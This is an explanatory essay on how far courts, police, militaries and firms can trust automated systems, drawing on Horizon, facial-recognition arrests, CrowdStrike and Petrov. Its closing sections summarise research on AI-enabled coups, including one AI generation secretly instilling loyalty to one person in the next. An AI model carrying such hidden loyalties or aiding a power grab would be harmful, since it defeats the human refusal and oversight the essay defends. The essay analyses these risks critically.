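The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* gives reasons for caution about restoring section 69 as a remedy. It blames the miscarriages on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and observes that no rule about computers can stop someone from misleading a court. Fraud cases may involve thousands of digital documents, and rape cases often depend on them too. If prosecutors had to prove that every device had worked properly, trials could take much longer.

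The Ministry is right that the presumption didn't cause the scandal by itself. Fujitsu staff were willing to vouch for Horizon, so a prosecutor could probably have produced a section 69 certificate. But the presumption made the concealment easier, because a prosecutor who doesn't have to show that a system is reliable seldom has to mention its known errors. The Ministry also accepts that changing the rule could help defendants challenge computer evidence.

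The Ministry has suggested treating ordinary digital material, such as text messages, differently from evidence that software generates. The distinction is useful because a text message from Hamilton would be evidence of what she wrote, and the phone's part in it would seldom matter, whereas her shortfall existed only in Horizon's calculations. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research group on AI in criminal justice, told the Ministry that section 69 and the presumption are both out of date. Restoring section 69, which dates from 1984, would leave courts without a good test for AI systems, whose results are often probabilities.

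The government has moved slowly. The Ministry asked for evidence in January 2025. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to restore section 69, but withdrew it after the minister hinted at a compromise. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes another minister, Lord Stockwood, saying work was under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion". As of late 2026, the government doesn't appear to have announced a replacement.

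The Post Office is opposing appeals over Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. In *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, Flinders reports that the Post Office's chairman, Nigel Railton, argues that it isn't clear how far prosecutors relied on Capture, and that there seems to be other evidence against those convicted. This could be correct, as it was for three of the 42 people in 2021. But the commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice examined the cases independently and referred them to the Court of Appeal. Christopher Hodges, who chairs the government's advisory board on compensation, told Railton that the Post Office had a "blatant" conflict of interest.

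### One face among 40 million

A facial recognition program compares a photograph of an unknown suspect with a database and returns the most similar faces, usually with scores. Florida's system holds about 15 million police photographs and 25 million from driving licences, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. If one innocent person in a million could be mistaken for the suspect in a blurred picture, the database contains about 40 such people. If the culprit isn't in the database, every face the program returns belongs to an innocent person, however high the score.

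Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests have followed such searches in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented cases by March 2026. In June, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of the people arrested, counted 15 in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The latest figure is at least 16, from Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, reported in September in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. These are minimum figures, because a defendant who never learns of the search can't report it, and an ACLU lawyer says some police avoid making notes about their use of AI.

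Most of the officers in these cases had instructions or rules not to rely on a match alone. The sheriff's office that runs the Florida database says the results are never "matches" and always require an independent investigation. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* describes similar warnings from the companies that sell the software. In Florence, Kentucky, police policy treated a match as a lead that could not establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without further investigation.

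A Florence detective, Ryan Kilmer, seems to have ignored that policy. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that in August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank. Kilmer ran his picture through a program, which returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile in another name. Kilmer decided that both showed the same man. In his sworn complaint he mentioned only "investigative tools" and said the faces matched, though Osorio had a different head shape, haircut and complexion. Osorio spent about two weeks in jail before he could show that he had been at work in Nebraska.

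On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer the immunity that often protects officials from paying damages. The judge assumed that Osorio's account was true, and it could still be disproved at trial.

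### Checks that confirm the match

In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Facial recognition software included Robert Dillon in a list of possible matches, and a restaurant employee then picked his photograph from a line-up. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the police had no other evidence when they obtained a warrant.

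But the employee's choice wasn't independent of the software. The program had searched millions of photographs for someone who looked like the suspect, so a witness who remembered the suspect's face was likely to choose the same man. If the program had picked an innocent man who closely resembled the suspect, the witness might make the same mistake.

A better check would have used information unrelated to Dillon's face. He lived more than 300 miles away, and a search of licence-plate scans had not found his car near the restaurant. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* quotes his complaint, which alleges that the officer omitted important evidence in Dillon's favour from the warrant application and ignored a report that the suspect was a "regular" customer.

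Two police forces responded differently to the same computer match in the case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. Someone had used fake identity cards to commit a series of bank thefts in North Dakota, and Clearview AI's software linked the photograph on one card to Lipps. West Fargo's police declined to seek charges because nothing else supported the match, but Fargo's police obtained a warrant, and marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025. She spent more than five months in jail. According to her lawsuit, travel and financial records would have shown that she was in Tennessee, and she had a neck tattoo that the thief lacked.

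An accurate program wouldn't prevent every such arrest. In another case from the Jacksonville area, a sex offender sent an undercover officer two photographs copied from a stranger's Facebook page. The software correctly identified the man in them, a supermarket assistant manager, and the police arrested him, though he had nothing to do with the messages.

### The case for using the tool

Police have a reasonable case for facial recognition if they treat its results as leads. A detective with a clear picture of a thief but no name may have no other way to continue. Eyewitnesses also make mistakes, and their misidentifications contributed to well over half of the American convictions that DNA evidence later overturned.

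The best figures come from other countries. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* cites Britain's Home Office, which linked live facial recognition to 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025. In a 2026 trial in Western Australia, cameras scanned more than 905,000 faces and raised 209 alerts, eight of which were wrong. The police there described this as an error rate of 0.0009 percent of scans. But an officer who receives an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which was 3.8 percent. That is still far lower than in the earlier example of insider-threat software, where about 95 percent of the people flagged were innocent.

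These results don't carry over directly to the American arrests. In Western Australia, police used the cameras to find people on a prepared list, and an officer could check the identity of the person in front of him. Kilmer and the officers who arrested Dillon and Lipps began with a picture of an unknown suspect, who might not have been in the database. American police have not published how many such searches they run or how many lead to the right person, so the 16 known errors could be a small or large share of the total.

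Eurasia Review suggests testing any arrest by asking what would still connect the person to the crime if the officer removed the program's suggestion. On the facts alleged, nothing would have connected Osorio or Lipps, and only a line-up built around the match would have connected Dillon. In the Horizon case, without the shortfall, the remaining evidence against Hamilton was that she had signed false accounts, which she did because of the shortfall. In a 2024 settlement with a man its police had wrongly arrested, Detroit agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek a warrant.

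### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame while the technology and its owners keep their reputation. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on the pilots, although the autopilot had suddenly left them to handle a confusing situation.

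Horizon fits this pattern in most respects. The subpostmasters stood closest to the system, couldn't inspect or correct it, and were blamed for its errors, while the Post Office and Fujitsu kept their reputations for years. But the subpostmasters were accused of thefts that had never happened, whereas Elish's operators are usually blamed for real accidents. The accusations also hid the software fault. Elish's idea explains less once managers know of the faults. If they let a prosecution continue anyway, they are deliberately shifting the blame, no longer just misunderstanding who controls a complicated machine.

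Detectives such as Kilmer do not fit this description well. He was the person nearest to the software, but he controlled the decision that mattered, since he could have phoned Osorio's employer before asking for a warrant. His department had also told him not to rely on a match. If Osorio's allegations are true, it is right to blame Kilmer. The people arrested had no control, but the police blamed them for other people's crimes rather than for the program's failure.

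A rule that treats matches only as leads can still leave detectives to take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The vendor and the police chief can cite the rule when an arrest goes wrong, even if the department gives detectives no time to investigate and praises them for quick arrests. One way to judge such a case, as with the Patriot crews, is to ask what a careful officer following his actual instructions would have done. In Florence, he would have looked for other evidence.

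Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes how software at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger showed several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. Richard Jager, a new police officer, suspected him of conspiring with the licensing authority to get them. Jager phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. Jager could have believed the documents, but he testified that the department customarily accepted such matches. The department had no written policy on them.

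In January 2026, Jager took full responsibility under oath for the arrest. Killinger's lawyers are also suing the city for failing to train its officers. If Jager described the custom accurately, disciplining only him would not change the instructions new officers receive.

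## What organisations lose when they remove staff

Richard Jager followed the casino's software, but he was standing in front of Jason Killinger and could have believed Killinger's driving licence instead. If the software had responded to the match by locking a door, Killinger would have had nobody to show the licence to. An organisation that removes people from a decision can easily count the wages it saves and the errors it avoids. The abilities it loses are harder to count, because it needs them only when something goes wrong and somebody has to handle a case the machine can't, repair the machine, or refuse an order.

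### The jobs left for the operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why skill tends to disappear just where it matters most. She was writing mainly about industrial plants that run continuously, such as chemical works. She describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them, but leaves them the tasks he couldn't work out how to automate. The operators then have to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

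Operators need practice to take over from an automatic system. An experienced operator can change the temperature of a process smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so operators who have spent years watching an automatic plant may handle it like beginners. Yet they take over only when something is wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

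An operator who takes over from a machine also needs to know how the plant behaves and what state it is in. People learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly gets no such preparation.

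Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. A plant that relies on people to watch a machine therefore needs an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some managers made operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

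The loss may take years to appear. The first people to supervise an automatic plant had usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack that experience. A firm could automate, see no decline in its staff's performance for a decade, and dismiss the warning shortly before its last experienced operators retire.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. That investment would reduce what a firm saves on staff by automating.

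The records officer at the aircraft-parts firm faces the same problem if the program handles routine requests and sends her only the doubtful ones. She learns from routine requests what each supplier normally asks for, and without them she has less to compare a strange request with. But Bainbridge also acknowledged that an operator who deals with frequent alarms gets plenty of practice. An analyst who investigates alerts all day may therefore keep the skills that someone guarding a very reliable system loses. Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on earlier research, with no experiment of its own.

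### Endoscopists without their AI

The best-known recent measurement of such a loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel with a camera. As part of a separate trial, the centres switched it on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare how the doctors performed without it before they had ever used it and after they had become used to it.

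The study compared 795 unaided examinations from about three months before the change with 648 from about three months after it, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

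The patients may have changed, however. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. The rate in the 734 examinations with AI was only 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance. In earlier randomised trials, AI raised the rate by about 8 points. Either the doctors had become less careful even with the machine's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

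There are other reasons for caution. The decline was steepest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if their autumn rates had been high by chance. Much of the decline came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the men's smaller decline could be chance. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

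A doctor with 27 years of practice is also unlikely to forget how to recognise a polyp in three months. The researchers suspect the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when the AI was off. If so, the study found a lapse of attention rather than deskilling in the strict sense, and the doctors might recover quickly if the AI were removed. A later study at a single centre followed doctors for three years, with the AI in half the examination rooms. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, called its results a reassuring signal. The medical evidence therefore doesn't settle how common the problem is.

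Comparable measurements for security staff are hard to find. In the closest case, the US Army admitted that Patriot officers had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles. But nobody tested the same officers before and after, and what they practised affected their skill at least as much as what the computer did for them.

Even a real loss of skill may be worth accepting. Suppose the records officer misses 20 percent of thefts when she works alone and the program misses 5 percent. After years of relying on the program, she loses a fifth of her ability to detect thefts, roughly the relative decline among the endoscopists, so she now misses 36 percent when she works alone. If the program is out of service 1 percent of the time and thieves strike at random, the firm misses

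99% × 5% + 1% × 36% = 5.3%

of all thefts, far fewer than when she did the whole job. Nearly half of all thefts would have to happen during breakdowns before the firm was worse off. But thieves don't have to strike at random, and one who can cause a breakdown, or hears about one in time, will choose that hour.

### Seventy-eight minutes and five days

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which crashed millions of Windows computers, is better evidence about recovery than about skill. CrowdStrike's security program, called a sensor, watches computers for signs of an attack. The company frequently sends the sensor small files that describe new patterns of suspicious behaviour. Because attackers change their methods quickly, CrowdStrike released these files with fewer tests than the sensor itself.

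CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing value. In February, the company introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, each of which the sensor would compare with a value from the computer, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because every pattern had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one.

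On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a particular value in the 21st field. An automated check, the Content Validator, had passed the file because it relied on the pattern type's definition, which wrongly listed 21 fields when the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor looked for the 21st value, it read past the end of its list. The sensor runs in the core of Windows, where such an error can crash the whole computer.

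CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for the release: tests on the pattern type in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and earlier successful releases. Four patterns of this type had been released successfully. Four successes are compatible at the 5 percent level with a failure rate as high as about 53 percent, by the formula for clean records given earlier. These four were even weaker evidence because none of them had used the field that caused the crash.

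The CrowdStrike outage is poor evidence that people should have been approving the files. A human reviewer might easily have missed the fault too, since the new file looked normal, but loading it on a few test computers would probably have revealed it. CrowdStrike's remedies were mostly technical. It added checks to the validator and the sensor, began to test every new pattern, and arranged to release patterns to small groups of computers first. It also hired two outside firms to review its code and gave customers more control over when they receive updates.

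CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected any computer that had not yet received it. But a computer that crashes each time it starts may never stay on long enough to receive a correction. According to GeekWire, someone had to repair these computers by starting them in safe mode, a stripped-down state, and deleting the file. This was simple, but according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, someone had to do it by hand on each computer unless the organisation's administrators could automate it.

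CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update in little more than an hour, but the cleanup took more than five days. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) says the company assigned hundreds of engineers to work with customers and published manual instructions and repair scripts. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97 percent of its level before the update by the afternoon of 24 July. It reached about 99 percent on 29 July.

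Delta Air Lines suffered more than most. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said the outage had cost half a billion dollars in five days, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that the company had to reset 40,000 servers manually. The outage also disrupted the system that matches pilots and flight attendants with flights. According to Fortune (2024), Delta's technicians then had to synchronise the applications so that they worked together again. Deleting a file takes only a set of instructions, but restarting dozens of systems in the right order requires people who know how those systems depend on one another.

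The number of technicians limits how fast an organisation can recover. Suppose, for illustration, that 40,000 servers each take 15 minutes to repair, or 10,000 hours in total. A thousand technicians working ten-hour days would finish in a day, and a hundred would need ten days. An agency that cut its administrators by 90 percent, as the NSA's director proposed, would risk a similar delay. It might hire contractors in an emergency, but in July 2024 every other affected organisation was looking for them too.

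Nobody seems to have compared how fast affected companies recovered with how many technicians they employed, so the outage doesn't prove that staff cuts slowed recovery. Bastian blamed Delta's heavy use of both CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Southwest and Alaska, which did not use CrowdStrike, had relatively few cancellations, so an airline could also protect itself by using different suppliers for different systems.

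Customers noticed the July fault at once because it crashed their computers. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a machine that compensates for a developing problem can hide it until nobody can control it. If the July file had instead made the sensor miss certain intruders, customers could have remained exposed for weeks, and a company with nobody checking the sensor's results would have been slow to find out.

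### Five missiles from Montana

A person is sometimes most useful when he refuses to act on a machine's report. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the commanding officer on duty at a secret centre near Moscow that received signals from Oko, a group of satellites watching American missile fields. According to Russia Matters, a satellite signalled that a missile had been launched from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, followed by four more. The system alerted the Soviet General Staff automatically, but Petrov had about ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real.

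Sun Journal describes 80 technicians and 40 officers jumping up and looking towards Petrov's post as the alarms sounded. He ordered them back to work and wondered why there were only five missiles, which didn't match what he had learned about a nuclear attack. He also knew the system had flaws. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says he decided in less than five minutes that the report was false, and calls the decision largely a guess. He later told The Washington Post, "I had a funny feeling in my gut."

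His doubt about the number was well reasoned. Suppose, using invented figures, that he had considered a real attack and a false alarm equally likely, and that one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The odds of a real attack would then be 0.01 to 0.5, a probability of about 2 percent. Even a 2 percent chance of a nuclear attack is terrifying, but waiting a few minutes for further evidence would do far less harm than retaliating against an attack that had never happened.

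Petrov was right that the alarm was false. According to RFE/RL, a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off cloud tops for a launch, and the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed. Petrov's superiors first praised him and promised him a reward, which he never received. They later reprimanded him over his paperwork and moved him to another post. He believed that the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists, and he said that nobody would have objected if he had reported an attack. An officer who saw how Petrov was treated might well have concluded that it was safer to pass on the machine's report.

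Stanislav Petrov kept a false report from reaching the General Staff with a human officer's endorsement, at a time of great tension between the Soviet Union and the United States. People often say that he prevented a nuclear war, but that goes beyond the evidence. He had no authority to launch anything. The General Staff had already received the alert, and others would still have had to recommend retaliation and order it. They might have had the same doubts as he did.

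Petrov was more of a scientist than a soldier, and he regularly worked 12-hour shifts at the centre to keep up his knowledge of the system, so he also wasn't the kind of operator Bainbridge worried about. A less experienced officer who had learned only to read the display would have had the same right to reject the alarm but fewer reasons to do so.

### False attacks on American screens

American staff had faced similar warnings a few years earlier, and their success depended less on one man's intuition. On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a full-scale Soviet strike. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that they showed 1,400 missiles.

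According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, long-range missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. The president's airborne command post took off without him. Six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training exercise tape into a computer in operational use.

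In a famous account, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to phone Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* repeats this account. But notes made at the time by Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, and made public in 2020, raise doubts about whether the call happened as Brzezinski described. Brzezinski may have confused two alarms.

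Odom took at least one such call himself. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, the Pentagon tells him that a warning system has detected a missile launched from a submarine off the coast of Oregon. This was also a false alarm, but Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes that were left.

On 3 June 1980 NORAD's computers produced another false warning, and officers held an emergency conference call to assess the threat. Three days later the computers produced nearly the same information. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that this time the staff resolved the warning without such a call, and that the airborne command post didn't move. Some bomber crews still ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The staff had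 evidently learned from the first warning, but people who have just seen two false alarms may be slow to believe a real one.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the automated parts of the warning system might occasionally produce misleading signs of an attack. Time reports that he also assured Carter that nobody would take an irreversible step because of ambiguous computer information. He could give that assurance only because officers stood between the computers and the weapons and had other sources to consult.

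A program could have done some of what the officers did in 1979. If it had required satellites and computers to agree before raising an alert, it would have rejected the training tape. People had also caused that alarm, and new procedures then prevented anyone from running a training tape on the main system. The officers were valuable because they waited when they noticed that two sources disagreed, even though nobody had foreseen this failure and written a rule for it.

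### The missile crews in *WarGames*

The film *WarGames* reached cinemas in June 1983, three months before Petrov's shift. In its opening scene, two US Air Force officers in an underground launch centre receive an order to fire their nuclear missiles, and one of them can't bring himself to turn his key. The order was part of a drill in which 22 percent of the missile commanders failed to launch. An engineer at NORAD persuades his superiors to take the men "out of the loop" and let a computer carry out the orders, despite a general's objection that he sleeps better knowing the men are there. A teenager then connects to the computer from his bedroom and nearly causes a nuclear war by starting what he thinks is a game.

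The engineer considers each refusal a failure, because an enemy might attack if it expects a fifth of the missiles to stay in their silos. The general thinks a man who hesitates may be the last protection against a mistaken order. The drill can't settle their disagreement because it records only how many people refused, and a commander also needs to know whether they would refuse mistaken orders more often than genuine ones.

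The real Air Force dealt with unreliable crews in another way. It grouped its Minuteman missiles into squadrons of 50 with five launch centres each, and two centres that turn their keys can launch the whole squadron at once. Suppose each crew has a 22 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least four of the five refuse, leaving no two to launch together, is

5 × 0.22⁴ × 0.78 + 0.22⁵ ≈ 1%

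so the squadron would almost certainly launch even with the film's refusal rate. This changes if all the crews have the same reason to refuse, such as an order that makes no sense in peacetime. They might then all refuse together, and no second centre would make up for the first. The design therefore protects fairly well against one officer's panic while leaving room for a refusal that many officers share.

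The Air Force kept people in its launch centres, but it also tried to exclude doubters in advance. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

### Whose cooperation a ruler needs

Refusal matters most when the danger comes from the top of an organisation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers to carry weapons, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. A leader who wants to seize power illegally must get enough of these people to cooperate through persuasion, payment or fear.

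The next step would be for leaders to replace people whose loyalty they have to earn with machines built to obey them. This could become possible with AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as planning, weapons design and administration, and with robots that can replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues don't think it would happen automatically, because many people would press for systems that obey the law, but they describe how it might happen gradually. In one of their scenarios, a government under military pressure hurriedly buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first if the two conflict.

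Once machines have replaced staff, a leader would need few supporters to take power. Strikes and civil disobedience would have less effect, since machines could do the strikers' work. The leader could even replace the people who had helped him.

Davidson and colleagues argue that refusal has restrained leaders, citing soldiers who would not take part in coups, employees who exposed their companies' misconduct, and the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973. President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The third official in line carried out the order.

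In October 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey Nixon's order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor. Their refusal didn't protect the prosecutor, because Nixon needed only one willing official and the next in line fired him. But the resignations caused a public outcry, the government had to appoint a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August. If a program had carried out the order, there would have been no resignations to warn the public.

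An organisation that removes staff also loses people who might refuse an unlawful order or report it. Suppose an unlawful plan needs everyone in a group to cooperate, and each person independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing. The chance that everyone cooperates is about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰) in a group of 100 and about 0.004 percent in a group of 1,000. By the same arithmetic, having fewer administrators looked safer to the NSA after Snowden, because there would be fewer potential traitors. But an organisation can't easily remove potential traitors without also removing people who would resist or report wrongdoing, particularly since its leaders may call someone a traitor whom others regard as a whistleblower.

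The three researchers acknowledge that their argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote it. Nobody has observed the danger they describe. It is a chain of plausible steps, and governments could interrupt any of them. Some of the steps resemble things people have demonstrated on a small scale. For example, the researchers warn that one generation of AI systems could secretly make the next loyal to the same person. Ken Thompson's altered compiler similarly passed its hidden instructions on to each new version of itself.

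### When people refuse wrongly

One objection is that people are an unreliable safeguard because they can refuse lawful orders. In March 1914, Britain's elected government was about to introduce self-government in Ireland. Dozens of cavalry officers at the Curragh camp there said they would accept dismissal rather than march against opponents of the plan, and so obstructed parliament, whatever the merits of their cause.

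People also panic, as the crew of the USS Vincennes may have done when they shot down an airliner their computer had correctly identified. They leak secrets, as Snowden did, and many obey orders they should refuse. In the first of Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest setting on a machine they believed was giving another man electric shocks. The shocks weren't real and the situation was artificial, but an organisation that relies on its staff to refuse a terrible order shouldn't assume that most of them will.

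A program can also refuse unlawful orders. It can apply the rule at any hour, and nobody can threaten its family. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups, and that independent groups test whether they do. This might protect the public better than relying on a frightened lieutenant to refuse.

But whoever controls the program can change its rules. A president can't change the consciences of 10,000 soldiers overnight, but he might be able to change the instructions of 10,000 robots with a single update. The researchers therefore also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to make sure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, though some, such as government oversight of AI companies, would be hard for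 any one person to abolish.

Rules for when a machine should refuse an order are also hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each claim that the other is breaking the law. A machine may have less information than an official about what has happened, and a leader could feed it false reports that an official could check by phoning a colleague or looking out of the window. Cases at an aircraft-parts firm are seldom so dramatic, but a records officer might refuse if her director told her to release a restricted drawing to a friend. A program would release it if the director had permission to change the rules.

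### Promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons

For nuclear weapons, several governments have promised to keep people involved. Their promises cover different parts of the process.

| Commitment | What people must control or do |
|---|---|
| Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on the use of nuclear weapons |
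| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end their use |
| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Positive human actions in carrying out the president's decisions on their use |

Petrov's case shows why the wording matters. He had to decide whether to believe a warning, not whether to use nuclear weapons. A government could replace everyone in his position with a computer and still keep Biden and Xi's promise, as long as a leader gave the final order. That leader might have a few minutes and only the computer's conclusion to go on. The two documents from 2022 are stricter because they also cover the actions that inform a decision, though a government could argue about which of those actions are critical.

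Russia did not join any of these statements. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on the order to retaliate if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts it was not fully automatic, because duty officers in a bunker had to act before the missiles could be launched.

None of the commitments provides for inspections, and the American law is a statement of policy that a later Congress could change. A government could also keep its commitment without giving the people involved time to think, a second source of information, or enough practice to recognise a false alarm. The officers who handled the warnings of 1979 and 1980 had other data to consult, and Petrov knew his system well enough to doubt it.
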